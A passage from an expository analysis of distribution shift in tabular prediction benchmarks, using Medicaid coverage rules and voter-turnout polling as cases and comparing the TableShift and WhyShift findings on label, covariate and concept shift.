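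During the pandemic, coverage depended on a person's past circumstances. A March 2020 law gave states extra money if they kept people enrolled in Medicaid, even when their income rose. Enrolment in Medicaid and the related programme for children grew from about 71 million in February 2020 to about 94 million in the spring of 2023. Suppose two men earned $28,000 in 2022, but one had enrolled in Medicaid while he was unemployed in 2020. He still had Medicaid and the other man did not, although a survey of their current circumstances might record them identically. A model trained on data from those years would give people with such incomes a fair chance of having coverage.

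The condition ended on 31 March 2023, and over the following year and a half states removed more than 25 million people. Most lost coverage for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form, not because the state had found them ineligible. A person's chance of staying covered therefore depended on whether the state could renew their coverage automatically and whether it had their correct address, neither of which is among the inputs.

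The survey answers may also have diverged from the enrolment files. Some people may not have realised that their state had kept them on Medicaid, and would have told the Census Bureau that they had no public coverage. A model trained on survey answers would learn from these errors, which would not appear in a state's own files.

### Premium credits and work requirements

A change in subsidies can leave people uninsured without changing whether they have public coverage. In 2021 Congress increased the tax credits that help people buy private plans on the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, and the increase lapsed at the end of 2025. Someone who then dropped a plan because it had become too expensive became uninsured. For a model that predicts whether people have any insurance, this is concept shift. But the TableShift task counts a subsidised marketplace plan as private, so the correct answer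 for that person is "no public coverage" both before and after. A model trained for this task would stay equally accurate while more of the people it classified as having no public coverage became uninsured.

The main new rule for public coverage in the federal law of July 2025 is a work requirement for some adults aged 19 to 64 in the Medicaid expansion group (Paluzzi, 2026, *Medicaid Work Requirements Start No Later Than January 1, 2027*). They must show 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, or be in school at least half-time. A monthly income of at least $580, the threshold for 2026, also meets the requirement. Pregnant women, parents of children aged 13 or younger, and people who are medically frail are among those exempt.

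Landi (2026), in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, reports that states can choose a grace period, until 30 June 2027, in which they neither refuse people coverage nor remove them for failing to meet the work requirement. A model trained on records from a state that does so would therefore reflect the old consequences for some months after the new rule formally begins.

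Once states enforce the rule, the link between employment and coverage could weaken or even reverse for some people. Until now, Carl would have stayed eligible for Medicaid if he lost his job, because his income would have fallen. Under the rule, he keeps Medicaid while he earns $1,000 a month, as long as the state can verify it, but he may lose it if he is out of work. The benchmark's inputs include whether he has a job, but not how many hours he works. They also omit whether an adult has a young child at home, which decides one of the main exemptions.

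Arkansas tried a similar requirement earlier. Aurrera Health's *Federal Medicaid Work Requirements* reports that more than 18,000 people lost coverage within seven months. According to one study it cites, many were probably still eligible but struggled with confusing notices and a system that accepted reports only online. If the same thing happens again, a model that correctly applied the eligibility rules to every person would still predict too much coverage. Outreach workers would most need to find the people it wrongly counted as covered.

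The 2025 law also restricts which immigrants are eligible for Medicaid, as KFF's *Which States Will Be Affected by Key Medicaid Provisions* notes. The benchmark puts all noncitizens in one category, so it combines people who lose eligibility with people who keep it. A model retrained on new records could learn the average effect but not identify who was affected.

Nebraska began enforcing Medicaid work requirements early, in May 2026. CBS News reports that about 70,000 of the state's roughly 346,000 Medicaid recipients are covered through the expansion, and that about 25,000 people could lose coverage. In June, PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* reported that it was too early to know the effect. If all 25,000 lost coverage and were all in the expansion group, Medicaid enrolment would fall by about 7% statewide but by about 36% in that group.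 An agency that tracked only the statewide rate could miss the larger drop in the expansion group.

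## Voter turnout: predicting who will vote in the next election

A different set of people votes in every election. Pollsters have to estimate who will vote, because supporters who stay home do not help a candidate. Campaigns make the same estimate to decide whose doors to knock on.

### Training outside the South

The TableShift voting task uses the American National Election Studies (ANES), academic surveys that have covered US elections since 1948. In presidential years, ANES interviews people before and after the vote. The model predicts whether a respondent voted from their answers about political attitudes, elected leaders and media habits. Gardner and colleagues trained models on respondents outside the South and tested them on respondents from 16 southern states and Washington, D.C. They chose this split with the primaries in mind, because states vote weeks apart and a pollster may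 have data from only one part of the country.

Turnout was 80.4% among test respondents outside the South and 75.4% among those in it.

| Method | Accuracy, outside the South | Accuracy, South | Shift gap (points) | Lead over "everyone votes", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 89.8% | 85.1% | −4.7 | 9.4, then 9.7 |
| Simple neural network (MLP) | 89.2% | 86.0% | −3.2 | 8.8, then 10.6 |
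| ResNet | 88.7% | 83.6% | −5.1 | 8.3, then 8.2 |
| CatBoost | 88.3% | 85.5% | −2.8 | 7.9, then 10.1 |
| LightGBM | 88.1% | 85.5% | −2.6 | 7.7, then 10.1 |
| Always "votes" | 80.4% | 75.4% | −5.0 | – |

Gardner and colleagues list LightGBM's gap for this task, which has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between a loss of 5.7 points and a gain of 0.6. Most of this uncertainty comes from the in-distribution test set of only 520 people. The benchmark was supposed to include only tasks with a statistically significant gap. This task qualifies under XGBoost, whose gap of 4.7 points is about three times its standard error, but not under LightGBM. Some loss of accuracy in the South is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. If Gardner and colleagues held out the South because it gave the largest gap, which is how they chose emergency patients in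 the readmission task, the true gaps are probably smaller than the measured ones.

Lower turnout explains part of the loss. If LightGBM correctly classified 95% of voters and 60% of non-voters in both regions, the five-point fall in turnout would lower its accuracy by 1.8 points, and chance could easily account for the rest. Turnout explains less of XGBoost's loss. Even if XGBoost classified every voter correctly, its accuracy outside the South implies that it classified about 48% of non-voters correctly, so the fall in turnout would lower its accuracy by at most 2.6 points. The other two points could be due to chance, or the same answers could mean something slightly different in the South.

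This shift reduces accuracy only slightly compared with the other cases. In the credit, hypertension and insurance tasks, the more common outcome in the training population was the less common one in the held-out population, so a model that favoured that outcome made more errors. In the turnout task, most people voted in both regions. People who follow politics closely also probably vote more than others wherever they live, in which case much of what the model learned still applies.

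However, the task tests models on people from a different place, although pollsters mostly need to predict across time. Gardner and colleagues explain that turnout is hard to predict because politics and the population change in the four years between presidential elections, but their split does not test this. The task has 8,280 rows, exactly the number of people ANES interviewed before the 2020 election, so it probably covers only that election.

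### People who say they voted

Both turnout rates in the task look too high. Gardner and colleagues quote a Census Bureau estimate that 66.8% of eligible people voted in 2020. ANES measures turnout mainly by asking people afterwards whether they voted, and some non-voters say they did. PoliSciData's *ANES Overestimates Voter Turnout* summarises a study of the 2012 face-to-face survey, which put turnout at least 13 percentage points above the true rate. False reports explained most of the excess. People who agree to a long interview about politics are also more likely to vote.

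Researchers can check whether survey respondents voted because each state records which elections a registered voter took part in, though not whom she voted for. Companies combine the state records into national voter files. ANES (2026) linked respondents from its 2024 survey to one of these files. It found 3,754 people recorded as voting and 850 recorded as not voting, and could not find another 672. Turnout in this group was 82% excluding the missing people and 71% counting them all as non-voters. Some of them may have voted under a misspelled name or an old address, so the second figure could be too low. Both figures are well above the roughly 64% of eligible Americans who voted that year.

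Recorded turnout also depends on which voter file is used. Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation, compared what its panel members said about voting in 2016 with five commercial voter files. Reported turnout was higher than recorded turnout in all five, by 4 to 13 percentage points.

False reports of voting can make a turnout model look more accurate than it is. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) cites earlier research showing that the non-voters most likely to claim they voted are white, older and attached to a party. These traits are also more common among actual voters than among non-voters. If a model predicts that a retired party member will vote, and she stays at home but tells the interviewer she voted, a benchmark based on survey answers counts the prediction as correct.

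### How pollsters and campaigns estimate turnout

According to the course text *Election Polling*, a pollster must decide whether to rely on what people say about their plans to vote or to use other data, such as voting records. The pollster must also decide whether to sort people into voters and non-voters or to give each person a probability of voting.

Nina, a hypothetical 26-year-old, voted in the 2024 presidential election but not in the 2022 midterms. A pollster calls her in September 2026. Using the traditional method, which Paul Perry developed at Gallup, the pollster asks her seven questions on topics such as her voting history, her interest in the campaign and whether she intends to vote. Her answers give her a score from 0 to 7. The pollster then forecasts the turnout rate and counts the highest-scoring people, up to that share of the sample, as likely voters.

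Pew Research Center's *Can Likely Voter Models Be Improved?* (2016) applies this method to registered voters interviewed before the 2014 midterms. Pew assumed that 60% of them would vote. Everyone who scored 7, 48% of the sample, counted as a full voter. The remaining 12% had to come from the 15% who scored 6, so each of them counted as four-fifths of a voter. The preferences of people who scored 5 or lower had no effect on the published result.

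The pollster can instead give Nina a probability of voting. The pollster takes people interviewed before an earlier election, checks the voter file to see which of them voted, and fits a model that predicts this from their answers and past voting. If Nina's estimated chance of voting is 45%, she counts as 0.45 of a voter.

The choice between a cutoff and probability weighting can change which candidate appears to be winning. Suppose a poll reaches 500 regular voters, 90% of whom will vote, and 500 irregular voters, 40% of whom will. Candidate A has the support of 52% of the regular voters and 40% of the irregular ones. A cutoff that drops the irregular voters puts A ahead with 52%. Weighting by probability gives 650 expected voters, 314 of whom support A, which puts A behind with 48.3%. The two methods would agree if both groups supported A equally. Errors in predicting turnout therefore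 distort a poll only to the extent that the people whose turnout is misjudged have different preferences from everyone else.

Campaigns can give Nina a turnout score without interviewing her. The voter file contains her age, her address, when she registered and which elections she voted in. To build a score for 2026, an analyst can reconstruct the file as it stood just before the 2022 midterms, train a model to predict from it who voted that year, and then apply the model to the 2026 file. A campaign might skip supporters with a score of 95%, who will probably vote anyway, and send volunteers to those around 50%. Polling firms also use these scores. Echelon Insights, for example, describes using them to balance a sample between people with high and low chances of voting.

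Every election is a new population for these models, partly because the last similar election is never recent. For November 2026, an analyst could train on 2022, which was also a midterm but is four years old, or on 2024, which is more recent but drew many people who vote only for president. The inputs also change meaning. In a model trained on 2024, "voted in the last general election" refers to the 2022 midterms, and a yes marks someone as a committed voter. In 2026, the same column refers to the 2024 presidential election, when many more people voted, so a yes is weaker evidence of commitment. Someone who votes only for president would be a "no" in the training data and a "yes" in 2026. The analyst also can't check the model against the new outcome until the election is over, when the prediction is no longer needed.

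### Stated intentions and past votes

The obvious way to find out whether someone will vote is to ask them. Rogers and Aida compared what 29,403 people said before three elections about whether they would vote with records of whether they did. The records also showed which earlier elections these people had voted in, so the figures can be used to compare how well stated intentions and past voting predict turnout.

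| Share who actually voted | 2008 presidential election | 2009 New Jersey election | 2011 Wisconsin recall elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would vote | 87% | 46% | 83% |
| Said they would not | 55% | 29% | 40% |
| Had voted in neither of two earlier elections | 58% | 36% | 42% |
| Had voted in one | 78% | 58% | 73% |
| Had voted in both | 93% | 77% | 90% |
| Had voted in neither, but said they would vote | 65% | 40% | 56% |
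| Had voted in both, but said they would not | 76% | 66% | 82% |

In all three elections, habitual voters who said they would not vote were more likely to vote than people who had not voted recently but said they would vote. Past voting also predicted turnout better than stated intentions did in a statistical model that accounted for age and sex. In 2008, stated intentions explained 4.0% of the variation in turnout, past voting 10.8%, and the two together 12.3%.

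The 2008 result for people who said they would not vote should be treated with some caution. There were only 201 of them, and some may have given that answer to get off the phone, since interviewers ended the call after it. These problems cannot explain the whole pattern, because past voting was the better predictor in all three elections.

Forgetting past behaviour does not seem to explain why people mispredict whether they will vote. In Wisconsin, 80.1% of respondents correctly recalled whether they had voted in an election that April. Rogers and Aida asked a random half of respondents about that election before asking for their prediction, in case the reminder made them more realistic. About 80% predicted correctly with or without the reminder.

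Callers can sometimes tell who will not vote despite saying they will. Rogers's *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote* describes a study in which most people who said they would vote did not. Those whom callers rated as certain to vote were twice as likely to vote as those rated unlikely to. Part of the difference came from how people sounded, including whether they seemed uncertain. Like a loan officer's impression of an applicant, these cues are missing from past records.

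Past voting is therefore a strong predictor of turnout, but it is better for ranking people by their chances of voting than for estimating those chances. In each of the three elections, people with more past votes were more likely to vote. But among those who had voted in both earlier elections, 93% voted in 2008 and 77% voted in New Jersey a year later. A model fitted to the 2008 rates would have ranked New Jersey's voters in roughly the right order but greatly overestimated how many would vote. Some of this difference is due to the sample rather than the election, because the New Jersey survey covered only Black and Hispanic registered voters who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006.

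### One set of interviews, sixteen turnout models

Pew Research Center's 2016 test shows how much a turnout model can change a poll's result. Pew interviewed 2,424 registered voters in September and early October 2014 about that year's House of Representatives elections, and later matched them to a voter file. It then compared 16 versions of four methods of predicting who would vote. The target was the preference stated in the interviews by those who went on to vote, who favoured the Republicans by 49% to 46%.

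This design removes the other usual sources of polling error. If people changed their minds later, that would not cause an error, because the target uses the same interviews. If Republicans were less willing to join the panel, that would not cause one either, because the target includes only panel members. A method could miss the three-point Republican lead only by misjudging which of these people would vote.

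The 16 versions gave results ranging from a Democratic lead of two points to a Republican lead of seven. A logistic regression on the seven standard questions, with a cutoff at 60% turnout, put the Democrats ahead by two. Pew Research Center reports that adding demographic and political facts from the survey changed this to a Republican lead of two. Adding past voting records from the voter file made nearly all the methods more accurate.

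Another method produced a tie at 47%. A lower turnout forecast would have moved this estimate closer to the actual result, but the forecast itself would have been less accurate, because 63% of the sample voted. A pollster who tuned the method to match the 2014 result would have used one error to cancel another, with no reason to expect the same in 2016.

### What went wrong in 2016, 2020 and 2024

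Errors in published polls mix three things that Pew's test kept apart: who votes, whom they choose, and who answers polls. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 2024 polls for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the US polling profession's main body, in *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*. Polls from the last two weeks of the campaign missed the margin between the two main parties by 3.3 points on average, compared with 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. They leaned towards the Democrats by 2.7 points in 2024, 4.6 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2016.

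Turnout models were not the main source of polling error in 2016 or 2020. For 2016, Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018), in *An Evaluation of the 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, point to late changes in vote choice, with some voters settling on Donald Trump near the end of the campaign. They also found that the samples in many state polls included too many college graduates, who favoured Hillary Clinton, and that the pollsters did not correct for this. The polling profession's review of 2020 ruled out several explanations but could not establish the cause. *Improving Polling Accuracy in 2025 and Beyond* (2025), by the Democratic polling firm Global Strategy Group, attributes most of the 2020 error to differences between people who answered polls and people who did not. The firm found that pollsters had also slightly underestimated Republican turnout, but that this contributed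 less.

Turnout contributed more clearly to polling errors in 2024. It rose in counties that had backed Trump in 2020 and fell in those that had backed Joe Biden, while most pollsters had assumed an electorate much like the last one. Pasek and colleagues estimate that this mismatch explains a moderate share of the polls' remaining lean towards the Democrats. Other errors came from differences in who answered the polls. In strongly Republican counties, for example, Republicans were harder to reach than Democrats, so even a poll with the right number of people from each county could include too few Republicans. Polls also overstated Kamala Harris's support among Hispanic voters, an error that a perfect turnout model would not have corrected.

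Part of the turnout error concerned people who had not voted in 2020 but did in 2024. Polls correctly showed that they leaned Republican but underestimated how many there would be. A model that relies on past voting is most likely to miss such people. People had also commonly assumed that high turnout among irregular voters helps Democrats. In their training course for pollsters, *Identifying likely voters in pre-election surveys*, Keeter and Igielnik (2016) still taught that Democrats are usually less likely to vote than Republicans. A pollster who set a strict cutoff in 2024 to avoid overcounting Democrats could have excluded many new Trump voters instead.

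Even so, pollsters who used voting records did somewhat better in 2024 than those who relied on what people said about their plans to vote. Those who gave each person a probability of voting also did better than those who sorted people into voters and non-voters. The evidence is limited because it comes from the 39 firms that answered a questionnaire, and firms with good turnout models may do other things well too.

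Records of whom people chose last time help pollsters correct for who answers surveys. Pasek and colleagues reweighted the raw data that firms had shared with them. With weights for demographics alone, the surveys overstated the Democratic margin by a little over five points on average. Adding weights for the 2020 vote reduced this to 3.4 points. But a pollster who weights the sample to match the 2020 electorate assumes that the same kinds of people will vote again, which was partly wrong in 2024.

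Polls were much less biased in the midterms between these elections. They leaned towards the Democrats by 0.1 points in 2018 and towards the Republicans by 0.6 in 2022. Pasek and colleagues suggest that midterms are easier to model because fewer occasional voters take part, so more of the electorate has a long record of voting. They add that Trump was on the ballot in all three presidential elections in which the polls leaned towards the Democrats, and that it is unclear whether the problem will persist without him.

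## What the cases show together: which kinds of change do the damage

In all five benchmark tasks, the trained model lost accuracy on the new population, but less than a constant prediction did. The constant prediction gives everyone the more common answer from the training population, so its loss equals the change in base rate. Gardner and colleagues list one accuracy gap per task, for XGBoost on insurance and for LightGBM on the other four.

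| Task | New population | Base rate, before and after | Trained model's gap (points) | Constant prediction's gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Other side of a credit score of 63 | 25.5%, 56.9% | −22.6 | −31.4 |
| Readmission | Emergency-room patients | 41.6%, 49.4% | −5.9 | −7.8 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight and obese people | 40.2%, 58.4% | −4.4 | −18.2 |
| Public insurance | Disabled people | 22.4%, 63.6% | −14.5 | −41.2 |
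| Voting | The South | 80.4%, 75.4% | −2.6 | −5.0 |

Larger changes in base rate mostly go with larger losses of accuracy, but not always. The rate of high blood pressure changed more than twice as much as the readmission rate, yet the model lost less accuracy on the blood pressure task. Losing less accuracy than the constant prediction also doesn't always mean that a model held up well. On the credit task, LightGBM started 9.8 points behind the constant prediction, so it had less accuracy to lose.

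### TableShift's three correlations

Across all 15 tasks and 19 methods, Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect straight line and 0 no linear relationship. The gap between the two accuracies had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in base rate. In-distribution accuracy and the change in base rate together explained 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy. Taken at face value, this means a builder could predict a model's accuracy in a new population from only its in-distribution accuracy and the new base rate.

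The first correlation mostly reflects how hard the tasks are. Sepsis is rare, so almost any model is right about 99% of the time before the shift and 93% after it, while readmission is hard to predict in both populations. LightGBM's results alone, with one pair of accuracies per task, also give a correlation of 0.81, although they involve no comparison between models. The constant prediction, which ignores the inputs, gives 0.84.

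How reliably the better model stays better after a shift varies by task, which matters to anyone choosing between models. On the insurance task, the correlation between performance before and after the shift is 0.71 among the ten methods that beat the constant prediction. On the voting task, it is only 0.23 among the 17 methods that did. Chance probably explains much of the difference, since the voting task has only 520 in-distribution test cases.

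The second correlation, between the gap and the change in base rate, follows partly from the definition of accuracy. Under strict label shift,

shift gap = change in base rate × (sensitivity − specificity)

A constant prediction has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, or the reverse, so its gap always equals the size of the change in base rate. Many of the benchmark's trained models behaved like constant predictions. On a task about lead in children's blood, all 12 methods had the same accuracy in both populations as answering "not elevated" for every child. So did 11 of 12 on the sepsis task and eight of 12 on the credit task. Each of these results strengthens the correlation but is no evidence of how a useful model responds to a shift.

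Gardner and colleagues also square the change in base rate, which gives a few tasks most of the influence. The insurance base rate changed about eight times as much as the voting one, so its squared change is 68 times as large. Squaring did not create the pattern, though, because for LightGBM alone the correlation with the gap is 0.68 using squared changes and 0.76 using plain ones. The figures for diabetes and high blood pressure are also swapped. The correct squared changes are 0.002 for diabetes and 0.033 for high blood pressure, but the error barely affects the correlation because the two tasks have almost the same gap.

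The 99% figure is much less impressive than it looks. Researchers normally measure how much variation a regression explains by comparing its errors with those of guessing the average every time. If the regression has no intercept (a constant term), statistical software often compares its errors with those of guessing zero instead, which almost any guess will beat. By that standard, guessing an out-of-distribution accuracy of 75.7% for LightGBM on every task counts as explaining 96% of the variation. A regression on LightGBM's 15 results explains about 82% with an intercept and 99.3% without one. Gardner and colleagues also report 99.3%, so they probably left the intercept out. Explaining 82% is still a strong result, but it leaves room for large errors on individual tasks.

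### A loss that the base rate cannot explain

The ASSISTments task has the largest gap and is also the clearest evidence against treating label shift as the general cause. The task is to predict whether a pupil using ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform for schoolchildren, will answer a question correctly. Gardner and colleagues trained models on about 700 schools and tested them on ten others. Pupils answered 69.5% of questions correctly at the first group of schools and 43.7% at the second, and LightGBM's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 59.1%.

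Strict label shift can explain at most 5.4 of those 34.5 points. LightGBM's overall accuracy was 93.6%, so it must have identified at least 79% of the wrong answers, even if it identified every correct one. Changing 25.8 in every 100 answers from correct to wrong would therefore add at most 25.8 × 21% = 5.4 errors. The other 29 points must have another cause, such as a change in how the recorded facts relate to the pupils' answers. However, this task counts as strong support for label shift in the benchmark's correlation, because its gap and its change in base rate are both large.

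The listed model clearly lost more accuracy than the constant prediction on only two tasks, this one and predicting deaths in intensive care. The same arithmetic shows that label shift could explain the whole gap in each of the five cases in the table, but it can't show that label shift did.

The AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, and strict label shift does not change it. Loza and colleagues found that the AUC of their nine tabular foundation models fell by between 0.003 and 0.060. It fell most on the childhood lead task, less on credit and least on voting. In the original study, accuracy fell most on credit, by 22.6 points, compared with 5.1 on lead. We would expect this if the changed base rate caused much of the accuracy loss on credit. On the lead task, accuracy fell only as much as it did for a constant prediction, so the accuracy figures did not show that poorer children were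 harder to rank. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and, for voting, very different amounts of data.

Gardner and colleagues also tried to measure covariate and concept shift, and found that neither was clearly related to the gap. This is weak evidence about concept shift, because their measure of it doesn't use the new population's outcomes. They train a neural network on the original population, then compare its internal representations of the inputs from each population. If every outcome in the new population were reversed, the measure would stay the same. It also ranges from 0.01 on the lead task to about 47 billion on one of the intensive care tasks, so one or two tasks can determine any correlation. Gardner and colleagues describe their measures as approximations that cannot show what caused a loss.

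### Dividing a loss between inputs and outcomes

Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion with WhyShift, a collection of tests that they also published in 2023. They found that concept shift was the most common main cause of lost accuracy. They ran 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations on five datasets. Three datasets come from the US census and cover income, public insurance and moving house, and the other two cover traffic accidents and taxi journeys. Most of the shifts are from one place to another.

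To divide a loss between causes, they used a method that Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky developed. It compares the two populations on a shared mix of people, one that gives most weight to kinds of people found in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of people with recorded facts *x* in the old and new populations, the shared mix is proportional to

p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Suppose a model is trained on data from state A, where 80% of people are under 40, and an agency uses it in state B, where 20% are. The formula gives a shared mix of half under 40 and half over. The model is wrong for 10% of younger people and 20% of older people in state A, and for 15% and 30% in state B.

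| Mix of people | Outcomes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| State A | State A | 12% |
| Shared | State A | 15% |
| Shared | State B | 22.5% |
| State B | State B | 27% |

The model's error rate rises by 15 points in all. Changes in the mix of people (covariate shift) account for 3 points in the first step and 4.5 in the last. The middle step compares the same mix of people under the two states' outcomes, so its 7.5 points measure concept shift.

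When the data has many columns, there are too many combinations of values to count the people in each, so the researchers train a second model to estimate which population each row came from. Rows that this model cannot confidently assign to one population get the most weight in the shared mix. The researchers also need known outcomes from the new population, so the method can explain a loss of accuracy only after it has happened.

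Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of populations between which accuracy fell by more than eight points. They attribute most of the loss to concept shift in 80% of these pairs in one passage of their paper and 87.2% in another. For seven pairs, they also tested how well accuracy in the old population predicted accuracy in the new one across methods and settings. The last column gives the share of variation explained.

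| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
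| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

The last row shows an artificial covariate shift. Liu and colleagues used only data from Californians and changed the proportions of people under and over 25, because they found hardly any natural examples in which covariate shift dominated.

When covariate shift dominates, accuracy in the old population is a good guide to accuracy in the new one, because the same rule holds in both and a model that has learned it better tends to do better in both. Under concept shift, learning the old rule better can make a model less accurate in the new population. Suppose 20% of people with a certain record have public insurance in one state and 70% in another. A model that learned the first state's pattern predicts "not covered" for these people, which is correct for 80% of them in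 the first state but only 30% in the second. A cruder model that predicts "covered" for everyone with a low income, including these people, is correct for 20% of them in the first state and 70% in the second.

A larger share of concept shift does not always make old accuracy a worse predictor of new accuracy. The taxi task had the largest share, but old accuracy predicted new accuracy better there than in any other place-to-place comparison. If every model makes the same kind of mistake in the new city, their ranking can stay the same even when the link between inputs and outcome changes a lot.

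### Finding the people whose outcomes changed

An overall percentage does not show which people a model has gone wrong for. Liu and colleagues therefore fit two models on the shared mix of people, one to the old population's outcomes and one to the new population's. They calculate the difference between the two predictions for each person, then use a small decision tree to find the recorded facts that go with the largest differences.

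Liu and colleagues tried this on the income task, with 20,000 people from California and 4,000 from Puerto Rico. The largest differences were among college-educated people in fields like management, business and education. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong suggests that language is the reason, because these occupations depend on it and the two places have different official languages. A California model that included language as an input did better in Puerto Rico. However, the two places also differ in their economies and living costs, and Liu and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

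The language example shows that whether a change is covariate shift or concept shift depends on which facts the table records. Without a language column, two people with identical records have different chances of a high income in the two places, which is concept shift. If language fully explained the difference, recording it would leave only a difference in how many people speak each language, which is covariate shift. Namkoong describes a similar case, an employment model trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland. Leaving education out of the inputs produced concept shift, because education affects employment.

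In the comparison of public insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana, Namkoong reports that the link between income and coverage changed most. Medicaid rules could well explain this, since Louisiana expanded the programme in 2016 and Nebraska only in 2020. But in the comparison between 2010 and 2017, just 13% of the performance loss is attributed to concept shift, although many states began expansion in 2014. A change in the law therefore need not be the main cause of the loss in every dataset that spans it.

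### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies classify shifts differently. Gardner and colleagues measure how much the base rate changed. Liu and colleagues ask whether people with the same recorded facts had different outcomes, and they have no separate category for label shift. Strict label shift changes everyone's chance of the outcome, so their method would count its effect on the kinds of people found in both populations as concept shift. The same change could therefore be evidence that label shift matters most in one study and that concept shift matters most in the other.

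A base rate can also change without concept shift. If a town's population ages, more of its residents will have high blood pressure, even if the risk at each age stays the same. A model that uses age will predict more cases and may stay just as accurate. Comparing the base rates of two populations is therefore not enough to show which kind of shift occurred.

The studies' findings on accuracy before and after a shift are also compatible. Gardner and colleagues' correlation of 0.81 covers both easy and hard tasks, while Liu and colleagues compare models on a single task and pair of populations. A lender that has already decided to predict defaults needs a comparison like Liu and colleagues'. However, Gardner and colleagues suggest that covariate shift may explain most of the losses that the base rate does not, which contradicts Liu and colleagues. Gardner and colleagues call this analysis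 exploratory, and it relies partly on the concept-shift measure that uses no outcomes from the new population.

The choice of populations matters as well. Liu and colleagues measured how much worse a model does in a new population than the best model trained on that population would do:

relative regret = error of the old model / error of the best local model − 1

If the old model is wrong about 30% of people and a local model would be wrong about 20%, the relative regret is 50%. This measure distinguishes a model that no longer fits from a population that is hard for any model to predict. On five common datasets, including one on public insurance, researchers trained models on the largest group by sex and race and tested them on the smallest. Relative regret was small, so the link between facts and outcomes mostly held across these groups. Relative regret was much larger between some places.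 Concept shift might therefore be less common in a collection that compares demographic groups than in one that compares states or cities.

Liu and colleagues' percentages describe population pairs with large losses, and a different set of shifts could give different figures. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2025), an expanded version of the study, covers eight datasets, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations, and again finds concept shift the most common. This is not independent confirmation, because the number of population pairs grew only from 169 to 172.

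Concept shift also appears to be a frequent cause of damage in models already in use. In the mortgage, heart surgery and Medicaid examples, the chances of default, death or coverage changed for people with similar recorded facts. These examples extend the evidence beyond the census and traffic data in WhyShift, but they are not a random sample of deployed models.

### Populations chosen because models failed on them

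TableShift's gaps are a poor estimate of how much accuracy a typical model loses in a new population, because Gardner and colleagues sometimes held out the group with the largest gap, as they did with emergency patients. Even a split that matched a known real-world problem had to produce a gap of at least one percentage point. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but it leaves out cases where a model lost little or no accuracy.

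Choosing the largest gap also favours groups whose results were bad by chance. If four regions had the same true gap, and each was measured independently with a standard error of 1.6 points, as on the voting task, the largest measured gap would exceed the true one by about 1.6 points on average. Chance matters much less on the insurance and readmission tasks because their test sets are large.

The sepsis task shows how much the choice of split can matter. Splitting the data between the two hospitals gave no gap in accuracy, and the benchmark leaves that comparison out. The split that replaced it trained models on patients who had been in intensive care for up to 47 hours and tested them on patients who had been there longer. The share of positive cases rose from 1.2% in the first group to 7.5% in the second, and accuracy fell by about six points, almost exactly as much as it would for a model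 that always predicted "no sepsis". The loss therefore comes almost entirely from the change in base rate. Two hospitals are too few to show that sepsis models generally work as well in a new hospital, but the omitted result is more relevant to a hospital considering another's model than the result that replaced it.

Selection probably also explains why the base rate moved in the same direction on all 15 tasks. The more common outcome in the training population was always less common in the new one, which lowers the accuracy of any model that tends to predict that outcome. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of this happening on every task would be about 1 in 33,000.

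Several models in use faced the opposite change. Kidney injury, deaths after heart surgery and mortgage defaults were already uncommon and became rarer during the periods researchers studied. This tends to raise accuracy, because a model that usually predicts "no" is right more often. But the models still overestimated risk, which could have led to unnecessary treatment or refused loans. A benchmark that selects populations by how much accuracy falls is likely to miss such failures.

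### Testing on later records

Most models will be used on cases from later dates than their training records, but standard benchmarks rarely test this. *TabReD* (2024) examined existing collections and found 53 datasets that might have drifted over time, but only 15 of them had the timestamps needed to separate older rows from newer ones. Its own benchmark uses data from companies and public modelling contests, such as records for predicting how long a restaurant order will take to cook. In each dataset, models train on earlier rows and predict later ones.

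The ranking of the methods changed when *TabReD* split the data by time instead of at random. With a random split, the training data may include rows from the same week as a test row from March, both before and after it, so a model can benefit from temporary patterns that could not have been learned in advance. Methods that rely on finding similar past rows may benefit most. A lender that uses a random split to choose a model could therefore pick one that does worse on next year's applicants.

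A random split is still right for some uses. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people working with the same payment records. The one looking for fraud among past payments can test on cases from the same period as the training cases, but the one trying to block fraudulent payments as they happen must test on later cases. If a model will serve new hospitals or countries, its training data should exclude all records from the hospitals or countries used for testing.

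*Beyond IID* compares 11 models on 142 datasets and finds that the best type of model depends on how the data are split into training and test sets. Tabular foundation models did best on small datasets with random splits and remained competitive when tested on later records in datasets of up to 100,000 rows. Older methods did better when the test cases came from groups that were absent from training. Even a well-chosen split tests only one aspect of deployment. A hospital that buys a readmission model from another hospital needs it to work on different patients, including those admitted several years after the training records end.

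## Whether robust training or newer models help

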